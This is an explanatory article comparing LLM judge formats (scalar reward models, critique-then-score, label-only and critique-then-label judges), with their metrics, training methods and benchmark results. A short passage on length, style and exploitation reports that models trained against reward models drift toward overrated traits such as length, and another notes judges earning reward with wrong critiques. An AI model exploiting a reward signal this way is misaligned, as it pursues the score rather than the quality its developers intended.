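# LLM Judges That Write a Critique Before a Preference Label, Compared With Scoring and Label-Only Judges

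## What a judge model is and the four forms its verdict can take

A judge model is a language model that evaluates other models' responses. It takes a prompt with one or more responses and gives a verdict, which is either a number for each response or a label naming the better of two. Some judge models write a critique of the responses before the verdict, and others give the verdict alone. The choice among these four forms can affect how often the judge agrees with people and how stable its verdicts are.

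People turned to judge models because much of what a chatbot writes has no single correct answer to check against. A program can check a sum or run code against tests, but no simple program can tell which of two travel blog posts is more engaging, and human ratings are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of judge models. It introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, math and coding. For the study, 58 expert labelers cast about 3,000 votes on which of two responses was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85% of votes, while two experts agreed with each other on 81%. The method is still in use, though the models in that study are long out of date.

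A judge's most visible job is ranking systems. It compares many models' responses to the same questions, and the wins add up to a leaderboard. The second job is best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several responses to one prompt, say 16, and the user gets only the one the judge picks as best. The third is supplying rewards in training, where the verdict determines which responses the training algorithm makes more likely. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on an open language model, describes two sources of reward. A checker supplies it when the answer can be verified, and for other tasks a judge compares each response with a fixed reference response. A reward model is a model that developers train on preferences to give responses a number, often to supply these rewards.

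Judges are trained and tested on preference pairs, each of which is a prompt with two responses, one marked as better. Usually a human labeler makes the choice, and when the pair is used as a test, that choice is the gold label, the verdict that counts as correct. The best-known collection is RewardBench, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. Its four main parts hold 358 pairs of ordinary chat, 456 of harder chat with trick questions, 740 on safety and 1,431 on reasoning, most of which pair correct code with buggy code. The designers looked for pairs where someone could check the reason for the preference. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made the test harder in *RewardBench 2*, which has 1,865 prompts and, in most parts, one right response among four. Models scored about 20 points lower on it.

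### One pair, four verdicts

Some pairs have no such checkable reason. *When Slower Isn't Truer* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces TruthfulVQA, a benchmark of questions about misleading pictures, and TruthfulJudge, a judge trained for it. One pair in the paper's annotation material answers the question of how many people are in a picture. Response A is "Two". Response B also gives two, and adds that they are a young girl and a man who looks much smaller because of perspective and distance. The reference answer is two, so both responses are right, but the label is A.

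A scalar reward model would read the question and picture with response A and output one real number, say 1.4, then read them with response B and output another, say 1.1. A wins because its score is higher. The model writes no text; a small output layer added to the language model computes the score. The scale is arbitrary, so a score means little on its own, and only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt can be interpreted.

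A critique-then-score judge would write a sentence or two on response A, for instance that it is correct and direct, and then give a score such as 9 out of 10. For B it might write that the answer is correct but explains an illusion nobody asked about, and give 8. These scores follow the scale that Fang and colleagues gave their human annotators, on which 9 stands for a correct, concise and logical answer and 8 for a correct one that is a bit verbose. *IRPM* (2026), a method for training judges of this form, puts the procedure as a formula:

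p(c, s | x, y) = p(c | x, y) · p(s | x, y, c)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, c the critique and s the score. The first factor is the probability of writing that critique, and the second is the probability of the score once the critique is part of the text. If the judge is run again, it may write a different critique, which can lead to a different score.

A bare-label judge gets both responses in one input and outputs "A". That is the whole verdict.

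A critique-then-label judge also gets both responses, but writes its assessment before the label. The example for this form is real, because the pair appears in TruthfulJudge's training data. According to the critique, both responses count the people correctly, B's extra detail is accurate but unnecessary, and A is more concise. The label A and a confidence of 0.75 follow. GPT-4o wrote the critique with the human label in its prompt, so the critique explains a verdict that a human had already given.

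The four forms differ in whether the judge writes a critique, whether it outputs a number or a label, and whether it judges one response at a time (pointwise) or two side by side (pairwise).

| Form | Critique | Output | Responses in the input | Verdict on the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward | No | Number | One | 1.4 for A, 1.1 for B |
| Critique-then-score | Yes | Number | Usually one | Critique and 9 for A, critique and 8 for B |
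| Bare label | No | Label | Both | A |
| Critique-then-label | Yes | Label | Both | One critique of both, then A |

A judge must read both responses to name the better one, but it can score responses either separately or together. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a judge trained to read all the responses together, write a critique and then score each from 1 to 10. The paper calls this pointwise because every response gets its own score. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, uses the word only for scoring each response independently. This narrower sense is more useful for comparing judges, since only a judge that never reads the two responses together is sure to be unaffected by their order.

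This overlap complicates comparisons of the four forms. Critique-then-label differs from a bare label only by the added critique. But going from critique-then-score to critique-then-label usually replaces the number with a label and also adds a second response to the input. If accuracy rises, we can't tell from this comparison alone which change was responsible.

Two practical details make the table's distinctions even less clear. First, whole-number scores can tie. If B had also received a 9, the critique-then-score judge would not have produced a winner. A label judge can return a tie only if its prompt offers that option, as the MT-Bench and TruthfulJudge prompts do. Second, many current models write a reasoning trace before they answer, so their label is not a bare label even if the user sees only a letter.

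### How to measure a judge

Accuracy is the share of preference pairs on which the judge agrees with the gold label. If a judge outputs numbers, the response with the higher number counts as its pick. Guessing gives 50% on pairs, about 33% when a tie is a third possible verdict, and 25% when there is one right response among four. Accuracy also depends heavily on the pairs, so accuracy on one test set is a poor predictor of accuracy on another. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with humans rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the quality gap between the two models behind the responses widened.

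Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. It is (p − e) / (1 − e), where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance. With 80% observed and 50% expected by chance, kappa is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five recent judges with human votes on 4,000 match-ups between nine systems, and the median kappa was 0.217. GPT-4's agreement with the MT-Bench experts, 66% once ties count, corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.49. The lower figure for recent judges doesn't mean judges have got worse, since MT-Bench included some plainly weak models and its labelers were experts.

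Order consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same response after the two swap places. It could be very low in 2023, when Claude-v1 was consistent on 23.8% of pairs of very similar answers and favored whichever answer came first on 75%. The best recent judges are far more consistent. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 changed its verdict after a swap on 2.2% of items in JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs. Smaller models still have trouble, though a reasoning trace can help. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), the order consistency of the small model Qwen 3 4B rose from 83.4% to 91.3% when its reasoning trace was switched on.

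Resampling consistency is how often a judge gives the same verdict when run repeatedly on the same input. If nine runs out of ten give A, the judge is 90% consistent on that pair. Verdicts vary because a language model assigns probabilities to its possible outputs and then draws one. The probabilities over the possible scores or labels are called the judgment distribution. A judge with 0.7 on A and 0.3 on B will give the same verdict on two independent runs 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The amount of variation depends on temperature, a setting for how random the draw is. At temperature 1, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found 86% agreement between runs of the same judge and 76% between different judges. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes setting the temperature to 0 as a common trick for steadier ratings. The judge then gives its most likely verdict nearly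 every time, so repeated runs no longer show whether its probabilities were split 70–30 or close to certain.

Some researchers instead report the entropy of repeated verdicts, which is 0 when all runs agree and rises as they disagree more. Five runs that split four to one have an entropy of 0.72 bits. Fang and colleagues call this measure self-consistency, so in their results a lower self-consistency score means more agreement between runs.

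Calibration is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a judge is well calibrated, three quarters of the verdicts it gives with 0.75 confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of verdicts with similar confidence, weighted by group size. A judge that reports 0.9 confidence on each of 100 pairs and gets 80 right has an error of 0.10.

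Any one of these numbers can be misleading on its own. A judge that always picks the first response is useless, but its resampling consistency is 100% because it gives the same verdict on every run. Its order consistency is 0%, because swapping the responses changes which one it picks on every pair. If the better response comes first in half the pairs, its accuracy is 50% and its kappa is 0, yet it can be perfectly calibrated by reporting a confidence of 0.5 every time. If a carelessly built test set puts the better response first in 90% of pairs, the judge's accuracy is 90%, but its kappa is still 0 because chance agreement is also 90%.

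Some real judges are milder versions of this one. In the *Reliability without Validity* data, Qwen 3 8B scored 0.979 on JudgeBench for agreement between repeated runs, where 1 is perfect, but 36.7% of its verdicts changed when the responses swapped places. Passing the swap test isn't enough either, because a judge that always picks the longer response has perfect order consistency but would get the example pair wrong.

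### How developers train a judge

A judge needs no special training. A developer can prompt a general model to compare two responses, write an explanation and finish with A, B or tie, which is how the MT-Bench judge works. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a progression from such prompts to supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, and more recently to reinforcement learning. Scalar reward models have a separate training method, which uses the numbers the model assigns to the two responses in a pair.

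Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce existing judgments by raising the probability of each critique and its label together, given the prompt and the two responses. TruthfulJudge was trained this way on about 7,100 judgments. If no judgments with critiques exist, developers can use rejection sampling. The model writes several judgments per pair, and the developer keeps those whose verdict matches the gold label and trains the model on them. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) used this method with a collection of 2.5 million training samples.

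Direct preference optimization (DPO) adds bad examples. Each training item has two judgments of the same input, for instance one ending in the right label and one ending in the wrong label. Without needing a separate reward model, the algorithm makes the first judgment more likely relative to the second, measuring both changes against a frozen copy of the starting model.

In reinforcement learning, the judge writes its own judgments during training, and a rule is used to score them. Liu and colleagues give a judgment +1 if it scores the known best response strictly higher than every other response, and −1 otherwise. On the example pair, 9 for A and 8 for B would get +1, while a tie at 9 would get −1. The algorithm then makes the rewarded judgments more likely. Label judges can be trained the same way, by rewarding labels that match the gold label.

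The rule checks only the verdict. A critique that praised response A for counting three people and then gave the label A would earn the full reward. *EnGRICH* (2026) calls such cases spurious successes and adds a second model during training to assess the critique.

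## Scalar scores from a trained reward model

A scalar reward model is a language model with a different final layer. An ordinary language model turns its input into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and its final layer converts that list into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). To build a reward model, developers replace that layer with a much smaller one, which multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds up the results to get the score, r. The model reads the prompt and one response, and the new layer usually computes r from the hidden state at the last token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a range of sizes from 350 million to 70 billion parameters. At any size, computing the score takes a single forward pass (one run of the input through the network).

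Nobody tells the model what r should be, since the training data contains only preference pairs. The link between pairs and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength p, and that item A beats item B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Lambert derives the version for reward models by writing each strength as e^r:

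P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training minimises the following loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the model gives the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the chosen response has a probability of σ(0.8) = 0.69 of being preferred, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17.

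Each training step pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down, with a gradient proportional to 1 − σ(gap). That factor is 0.31 in the example, 0.69 if the two scores are swapped, and only 0.02 once the gap reaches 4. The model therefore learns mostly from pairs it ranks wrongly or scores closely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

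A preference pair records which response won but not by how much. To account for the strength of the preference, the Llama 2 team subtracted a margin from the gap inside σ. If annotators rated two responses 5 and 2, for instance, the margin could be 3, and a gap of 3 would then give only even odds. According to Lambert, the Llama team dropped the margin in Llama 3 because the improvements shrank at larger scale.

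### What the form guarantees

The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding 100 to both scores in the example leaves the gap at 0.8 and the loss at 0.37. The added constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because training never compares responses to different prompts. So a single score means little on its own, and a response that gets 1.2 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than a response that gets 0.4 on another.

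This is harmless in most uses. Best-of-N sampling only compares responses to the same prompt. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, subtracts the average score for a prompt's responses from each score, which cancels any constant added to all of them. But it is a problem for a developer who filters a dataset by keeping every response above a fixed score, because the loss does not put scores for different prompts on a common scale.

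The gap between two scores gives the predicted odds that the higher-scoring response is preferred. A gap of 0.8 corresponds to odds of about 2.2 to 1, or a probability of 0.69. Doubling every score would raise the predicted probability to 0.83 without changing any verdict.

Swapping the two responses exactly reverses the probabilities. The model scores each response without seeing the other, so both scores stay the same, and σ(−0.8) = 1 − σ(0.8) = 0.31. Order consistency is therefore 100% by construction, though a model that is wrong about a pair is wrong in both orders. Repeated runs also agree, because the model doesn't draw its score at random. Generative judges give their verdict as text, and *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test of judges on legal questions, has to run them on each pair twice, once in each order, and average the results.

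Preferences derived from scalar scores can't form a cycle. If r_A > r_B and r_B > r_C, then r_A > r_C, because the scores are real numbers. The Bradley–Terry model also fixes the strength of the third preference, since score gaps add. If A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.69, then A must beat C with probability 0.83.

A judge that compares two responses at a time can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) resolve such cycles when using a pairwise judge to rank groups of responses for reinforcement learning. They run the judge several times on each pair, count the votes, and build a ranking that overrides as few votes as possible. A scalar model avoids this work and scores 16 responses in 16 runs, while comparing every pair once would take 120.

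### What one number can't express

Two real-valued scores are almost never equal, so in practice the model always ranks one response above the other. Even equal scores wouldn't necessarily mean a tie, because they give a preference probability of 0.5, which fits both responses that everyone finds equally good and responses that people are evenly divided over.

A scalar model can still approximate a tie by giving similar scores to equally good responses. Malik and colleagues test this in RewardBench 2 with 102 prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, by a margin larger than the spread among the right answers. Results vary widely, even within the Skywork-Reward-V2 family of scalar models (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). An 8-billion-parameter (8B) member scores 81.2 on these prompts and the 0.6B member scores 34.0.

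A response also gets the same score whichever response it is compared with, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the model's weaknesses. This matters if the deciding quality changes from pair to pair. Someone might prefer A to B for its honesty, B to C for its accuracy, and C to A for its helpfulness, and no set of three scores can reproduce that cycle.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a general preference model that can represent cyclic preferences. It gives each response a vector instead of a number. In the simplest version, A is a point (a₁, a₂), B is a point (b₁, b₂), and the score of A against B is a₁b₂ − a₂b₁. Swapping A and B flips the sign, so the result still doesn't depend on their order. If three responses lie 120 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin, each one beats the next by 0.87, which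 corresponds to a probability of 0.70, and the preferences form a cycle. The ordinary scalar model is the special case in which every response has the same second coordinate.

Zhang and colleagues tested both models on preference cycles they built from responses rated for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The general preference model got 100% of the comparisons right, and the scalar model got between 50% and 63%. A scalar model can get at most 67% right, because any ranking of three responses contradicts at least one of the three preferences in a cycle.

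On ordinary benchmarks the advantage is much smaller. In the same paper, the general preference model beat the scalar one on RewardBench by 7.4 points with a 2B base model, but by only 1.3 points with an 8B one. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a cyclic part to a scalar score. With an 8B base model, RewardBench 2 scores were 70.1 for the scalar model, 70.1 for the general preference model and 71.0 for the combination. The paper emphasises the combination's better result on ties, but the difference is one prompt out of 102. These tests could hardly have shown a large benefit, because most of RewardBench 2 compares one right response with three wrong ones, so its gold labels contain no cycles. How often real human preferences form such cycles remains an open question.

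The score also comes without reasons. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes scalar models as efficient and often strong on data like their training data, but as giving no explanation for their scores. In the example of the two people in a picture, the scores of 1.4 and 1.1 don't show whether A scored higher because it was shorter or for some other reason. A single number also combines different qualities, so a safe but unhelpful response can get the same score as a helpful but slightly unsafe one.

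### Reasoning in one pass

A scalar reward model produces its score in one forward pass, so it can't write out its reasoning or recheck a doubtful step before scoring. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, argue that this limits its accuracy, so their models write a critique first.

Results on JudgeBench, the set of difficult response pairs, give some support to the complaint. Liu and colleagues at Skywork compared their models there with OpenAI's o3-mini, a 2025 model that writes a reasoning trace and can be set to low, medium or high effort. Accuracy for o3-mini rose from 74.8% on low to 81.9% on medium and 86.2% on high. A scalar model has no such setting. The 8B Skywork model scored 80.0%, between o3-mini's low and medium results.

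The gap depends on the subject. At high effort, o3-mini got every coding pair right, compared with 78.6% for the Skywork model. It also scored higher on reasoning, 89.8% to 75.5%. The two were about level on math, and the Skywork model scored higher on knowledge, 76.6% to 67.5%. This roughly fits the idea that one-pass scoring hurts most where a judge has to trace several steps, though the math result doesn't fit so well.

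In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) found a clearer gap on long mathematical solutions. Most scalar models picked the correct solution around 70% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 90.2% of the time. They attribute the gap to chain-of-thought reasoning, but the models also differ in base model and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

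### Length, style and exploitation

A model that can't reason through a response may still score responses well by relying on features that good ones tend to share. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* explains that if most of the preferred responses in the training data are detailed and polite, the model may give more weight to these traits even on prompts where they are irrelevant.

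RM-Bench, another test of reward models, measures this by varying the style of right and wrong responses. The right response has the more elaborate style in easy pairs, and the wrong one does in hard pairs. INF-ORM, a 70B scalar model that was among the best on RewardBench, fell from 92.1% on easy pairs to 54.0% on hard ones. An older 27B Skywork model fell from 88.9% to 42.1%, which is worse than guessing. The 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored 97.0% and 86.5%, so this weakness isn't inherent in scalar models, though the 0.6B version scored only 54.8% on hard pairs.

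Such errors matter more when another model trains on the scores. The reward model learned from a fixed set of pairs, but training reinforces any response that scores highly, including kinds of responses that no annotator compared. If the reward model slightly overrates length, responses get longer. Lambert calls this over-optimization. Developers limit it with a penalty that applies when the model being trained drifts too far from the starting model.

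Judges with richer scores have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues trained a chatbot for three rounds against 8B versions of their general preference model and their scalar model. With one training algorithm, the chatbot's average response grew from 1,959 tokens to 3,249 under the general preference model, but only to 1,969 under the scalar one.

### Where scalar models stand

The original RewardBench is no longer very useful for comparing the best models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training. RewardBench 2 is more informative because most of its prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. The table shows some of its results in percent. Malik and colleagues prompted the general models both to pick the best response and to rate each one, and reported whichever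 method worked better.

| Judge | Type | Average | Factuality | Math | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar | 84.1 | 84.6 | 77.6 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit, Qwen 2.5 72B | Generative | 82.1 | 87.2 | 72.7 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Generative | 79.5 | 75.5 | 89.8 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Generative | 76.5 | 82.7 | 74.9 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
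| Malik and colleagues' own 70B model | Scalar | 76.1 | 81.3 | 69.9 | 86.5 | 88.3 |

An 8B scalar model ranks first, ahead of LMUnit, which is nine times its size and scores responses against written criteria. The scalar model's largest lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is on Focus, which tests whether a response stays on topic, but Gemini is 12 points ahead on math.

Scalar reward models and generative judges are nearly level on long responses. On Huang and colleagues' long-form benchmark, a 3B Skywork-Reward-V2 model had the highest average at 74.9%, followed by GPT-4.1 at 74.6% and Claude Opus 4 at 74.4%. The gaps on individual tasks were much larger. The 3B model beat GPT-4.1 by 87.5% to 58.0% on question answering, but lost by 57.3% to 70.6% on answers based on retrieved documents. Except in the math part, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the gold labels instead of people, so the results partly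 measure agreement with other judge models.

In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert still says that generative judges tend to trail reward models on such tests. But the general models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since. A small scalar model could match the best general models of mid-2025, but these scores don't show that it would match today's.

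### How far good data closes the gap

Skywork-Reward-V2 differs from earlier scalar models mainly in its training data, not its scoring method, which still uses the plain Bradley–Terry loss described above. The team collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and trained on a curated 26 million. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the 8B Llama model scored 85.8, against 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which has 70B parameters.

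The curation had two stages. In the first, annotators checked pairs using search engines and other AI models, but made the final decisions themselves. Language models then labeled more pairs, with similar human-labeled examples in their prompts, and the team focused on the kinds of pairs its current reward model got wrong. The second stage was fully automatic. It kept pairs whose labels agreed with the reward models trained so far, and used language models to relabel many of the others.

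Quantity alone achieved very little. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs failed to improve on a model trained with the small starting set. By contrast, about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of an early version of the data, were enough for an 8B model to pass the previous 70B leader. Liu and colleagues at Skywork also compared ways of checking the data:

| What the human annotators had | Average score | Gain over starting model |
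|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also notes on the task and the qualities to look for | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines and other tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

In a separate test, filtering with language models but no human guidance added only 0.1 points, so much of the gain seems to come from labels that took time and research to produce. The reward model scores in one pass, but its training labels came from people and models that examined the responses more slowly.

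The base model also affects the score. An 8B Qwen 3 model trained on the same 26 million pairs averaged 79.3, more than six points below the 8B Llama model.

Good data has let scalar models catch up with the general judges of 2025 on average, but the best curated 8B model still trails in coding and multi-step reasoning on JudgeBench, and in math on RewardBench 2. These results don't show that scalar models make better use of data, since the competing judges didn't train on the same pairs. When Wang and colleagues trained a scalar model and a generative judge on the same dataset, the generative judge ranked responses better, though most of its advantage disappeared when it supplied rewards for reinforcement learning.

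A high test score also doesn't make a reward model a good choice for every use. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models for best-of-16 sampling and found that RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly with the results (0.87). They then trained a chatbot with each of 17 reward models. Very weak ones gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 did about equally well. Some of the top scorers did worse because they came from a different base model than the chatbot or were trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the leading model itself.

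## A critique followed by a score

In August 2024, Ankner and colleagues introduced reward models that write critiques, which they named CLoud, short for Critique-out-Loud. A CLoud model has a reward layer alongside the usual final layer that predicts tokens. It reads a prompt and one response, writes a critique using the token layer, and then computes a real-number score using the reward layer. In one example from the paper, the prompt is a question about how to improve reward models, and the response contains two suggestions, better preference data and a better preference model. The model writes that both suggestions are correct but that the response fails to mention writing critiques out loud, and it gives the response a score of 0.379.

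### Training CLoud

The training data consists of preference pairs with a critique of each response. Ankner and colleagues took prompts from two public datasets and sampled two responses to each from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The much larger Llama-3.1-405B then picked the better response and wrote the critiques, so the labels come from one model rather than from people.

Training has three steps. First, the model learns to write critiques by imitating the teacher's, with this loss for each critique:

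L_critique = −Σₜ log p(cₜ | x, y, c₁ … cₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y the response and cₜ the t-th token of the critique. Second, the fine-tuned model writes its own critique, ĉ, of every response in the training set, and these replace the teacher's. Third, the developers add the reward layer and train the whole model on a joint loss:

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺, ĉ⁺) − r(x, y⁻, ĉ⁻)) + λ · L_critique

The plus and minus signs mark the chosen and rejected responses. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, with the critique added to the input. The second term, weighted by λ, keeps the model able to write critiques and is now summed over the model's own critiques of both responses.

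The second step is there because the finished model runs without the teacher. A reward layer trained on a 405B model's critiques would then have to work with an 8B model's critiques, which contain different mistakes.

### What the critiques added

On RewardBench, CLoud beat classic reward models by 4.65 points with an 8B base model and by 5.84 with a 70B one. The gains were smaller in best-of-16 sampling on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts. There, the selected responses' win rate against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rose by 1.84 points with the 8B model and 0.89 with the 70B one. Llama-3.1-405B supplied the training labels and also judged these comparisons, so the win rates partly measure how well each reward model had learned the 405B model's preferences.

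Skipping the second training step and using the teacher's critiques instead of the model's own lowered RewardBench accuracy by 5.60 points at 8B and 3.03 points at 70B. It also lowered the best-of-16 win rate by 3.31 and 1.56 points, respectively. In three of these four cases, the loss exceeds the gain from critiques, so the model would have done worse than one that writes no critiques.

These results cover Llama 3 models from 2024. CLoud was trained on the 405B model's critiques, while the classic models were trained only on its labels, so some of the gain could come from the extra information rather than from reasoning before the score.

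### Where the critiques come from

In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) varied which model wrote the critiques. A separate model writes them, both in training and at test time, and the reward model only scores. They trained the reward models on 5,000 human-labeled pairs. Critiques by GPT-4 Turbo raised the RewardBench average by 16 points for a reward model built on a 7B Llama 2 base model and by 14 points for one built on a 35B base model. Critiques by a 7B Llama 2 chat model made the smaller reward model less accurate.

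The benefit largely disappeared when the starting model was already good at judging preferences. On Command R, a 35B model with earlier preference training, GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised accuracy on trick questions from 73.9% to 82.5% but lowered it in the other three parts of RewardBench. The benefit also disappeared with more training data. With about 200,000 training pairs, reward models performed equally well with and without critiques by Command R+.

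Ye and colleagues estimate that one pair with a good critique can be as useful as about 40 pairs without one, since 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques beat 200,000 without any. That figure needs some care because GPT-4 Turbo also critiqued the test responses, so the reward model scored them with the help of critiques from a much stronger model.

*Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes the outside model. Its method, Critic-RM, uses Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as both the critic and the base of the reward model. The critic writes ten critiques of each response, each with a score from 1 to 10. A pair stays in the training set only if the chosen response has the higher average score. The model then either merges the critiques into summaries or rates them and keeps the best two. The 1-to-10 scores are used only for filtering,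 and the final reward comes from a trained layer, as in CLoud.

The loss is a weighted sum whose weights change during training:

L = λ(t) · L_critique + (1 − λ(t)) · L_reward

In the first of two passes through the data, λ is 1 and the model learns only to write critiques. In the second pass, λ falls steadily to 0.1. Yu and colleagues chose this schedule because critique writing improves with repeated training on varied examples, while reward models tend to overfit after one pass.

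They also retrained CLoud and a classic reward model on the same pairs and base model. The table shows RewardBench accuracy in percent.

| Reward model | One critique | Average over 32 critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Classic, no critique | 86.4 | – |
| CLoud | 87.6 | 88.5 |
| Critic-RM, summarized critiques | 89.6 | 90.5 |
| Critic-RM, best-rated critiques | 90.5 | 91.0 |

CLoud beats the classic model by only 1.2 points here, compared with 5.84 in the original paper at the same model size. The classic model was much stronger, at 86.4% instead of about 77%, which fits the pattern that critiques help weak reward models most. But Critic-RM still gained 3.2 to 4.1 points without a stronger teacher, so information from a teacher can't fully explain the gains. Accuracy dropped when Yu and colleagues removed the filter, kept λ constant, or trained the reward before the critiques.

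A smaller test suggests that critiques make a reward model rely less on formatting. In RewardBench's math part, people wrote most of the correct solutions and GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones, and the two mark the final answer differently. A reward model can therefore pick the correct solution by its formatting. When Yu and colleagues gave both the same format, the classic model fell from 80.3% to 76.9%, while the two versions of Critic-RM lost 0.7 and 0.4 points.

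Human critiques are the third possible source. For Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MM-RLHF*, more than 50 annotators spent two months scoring and ranking responses to questions about images and videos, and wrote down their reasons. The notes were accurate but terse, so GPT-4o expanded them under instructions not to add new claims. A 7B model learned to write these critiques while its reward layer learned to score from them. The reward layer thus trained on reference critiques, which is the choice that hurt CLoud. The results are for 170 test pairs:

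| Critiques used for scoring | Pairs ranked correctly | Questions with every pair correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 50% |
| The model's, after training on the original notes | 79% | 57% |
| The model's, after training on the expanded notes | 85% | 67% |
| Human critiques supplied at test time | 93% | 87% |

The gain from 75% to 85% is 17 pairs. The last row overstates what a perfect critic could achieve, because an annotator's reasons for a ranking can reveal the ranking. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a version trained on the model's own critiques, so their results don't conflict with CLoud's.

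### Numbers written as text

In all of these models, a trained layer computes the score. Other critique-then-score judges write the number as text at the end of the critique, and a program extracts it. With written scores, the prompt can define what each score means, which it can't do for a trained layer, but ties are much more common.

In Ye and colleagues' tests, Command R+ scored responses one at a time from 0 to 10 and gave the better response the higher score in only 6.7% of RewardBench's reasoning pairs. Ties counted as errors, and a result so far below 50% suggests that most pairs tied. Asking for a critique first raised the figure to 36.9%.

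A judge that computes its score with a trained layer also needs different training from one that writes its score as text. The Bradley–Terry loss can adjust the layer directly, because a small change in the weights changes the score slightly. A written score is a sampled token, so developers instead train the model to imitate whole judgments that rank the responses correctly, or reward it for producing them.

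Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek trained the judge DeepSeek-GRM to read all the responses together. It writes principles for judging responses to the given prompt, then writes critiques and scores. In the first training stage, the team used rejection sampling on three judgments per item from an existing model and dropped items as too easy if all three were right. They also collected judgments from prompts that revealed the best response, but the model sometimes took shortcuts in those critiques, especially on reasoning tasks. The second stage was reinforcement learning, which raised the average over several benchmarks from 68.8 to 69.9.

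Liu and colleagues trained other types of judge from the same 27B base model, using the same data as far as each format allowed. PPE Correctness uses questions with checkable answers, and RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Judge | Average | PPE Correctness | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward | 68.6 | 66.7 | 57.9 |
| CLoud | 68.7 | 62.4 | 63.4 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 69.9 | 59.8 | 69.0 |
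| Critique-then-label | 67.8 | 58.8 | 64.8 |

The averages are close, and CLoud's is no better than the scalar model's, though this version of CLoud used one model for the critique and another for the score. The differences between tasks are much larger. The scalar model leads DeepSeek-GRM by 6.9 points on checkable questions and trails it by 11.1 points on RMB. This fits poorly with the idea that critiques help most with reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that judges like DeepSeek-GRM need stronger reasoning skills to examine answers to checkable questions properly. The critique-then-label judge came last, but it could use only pairs of responses in reinforcement learning, while DeepSeek-GRM also trained on single responses and larger sets. Critique-then-score does not always beat critique-then-label, and it had a weak result in the TruthfulJudge experiment.

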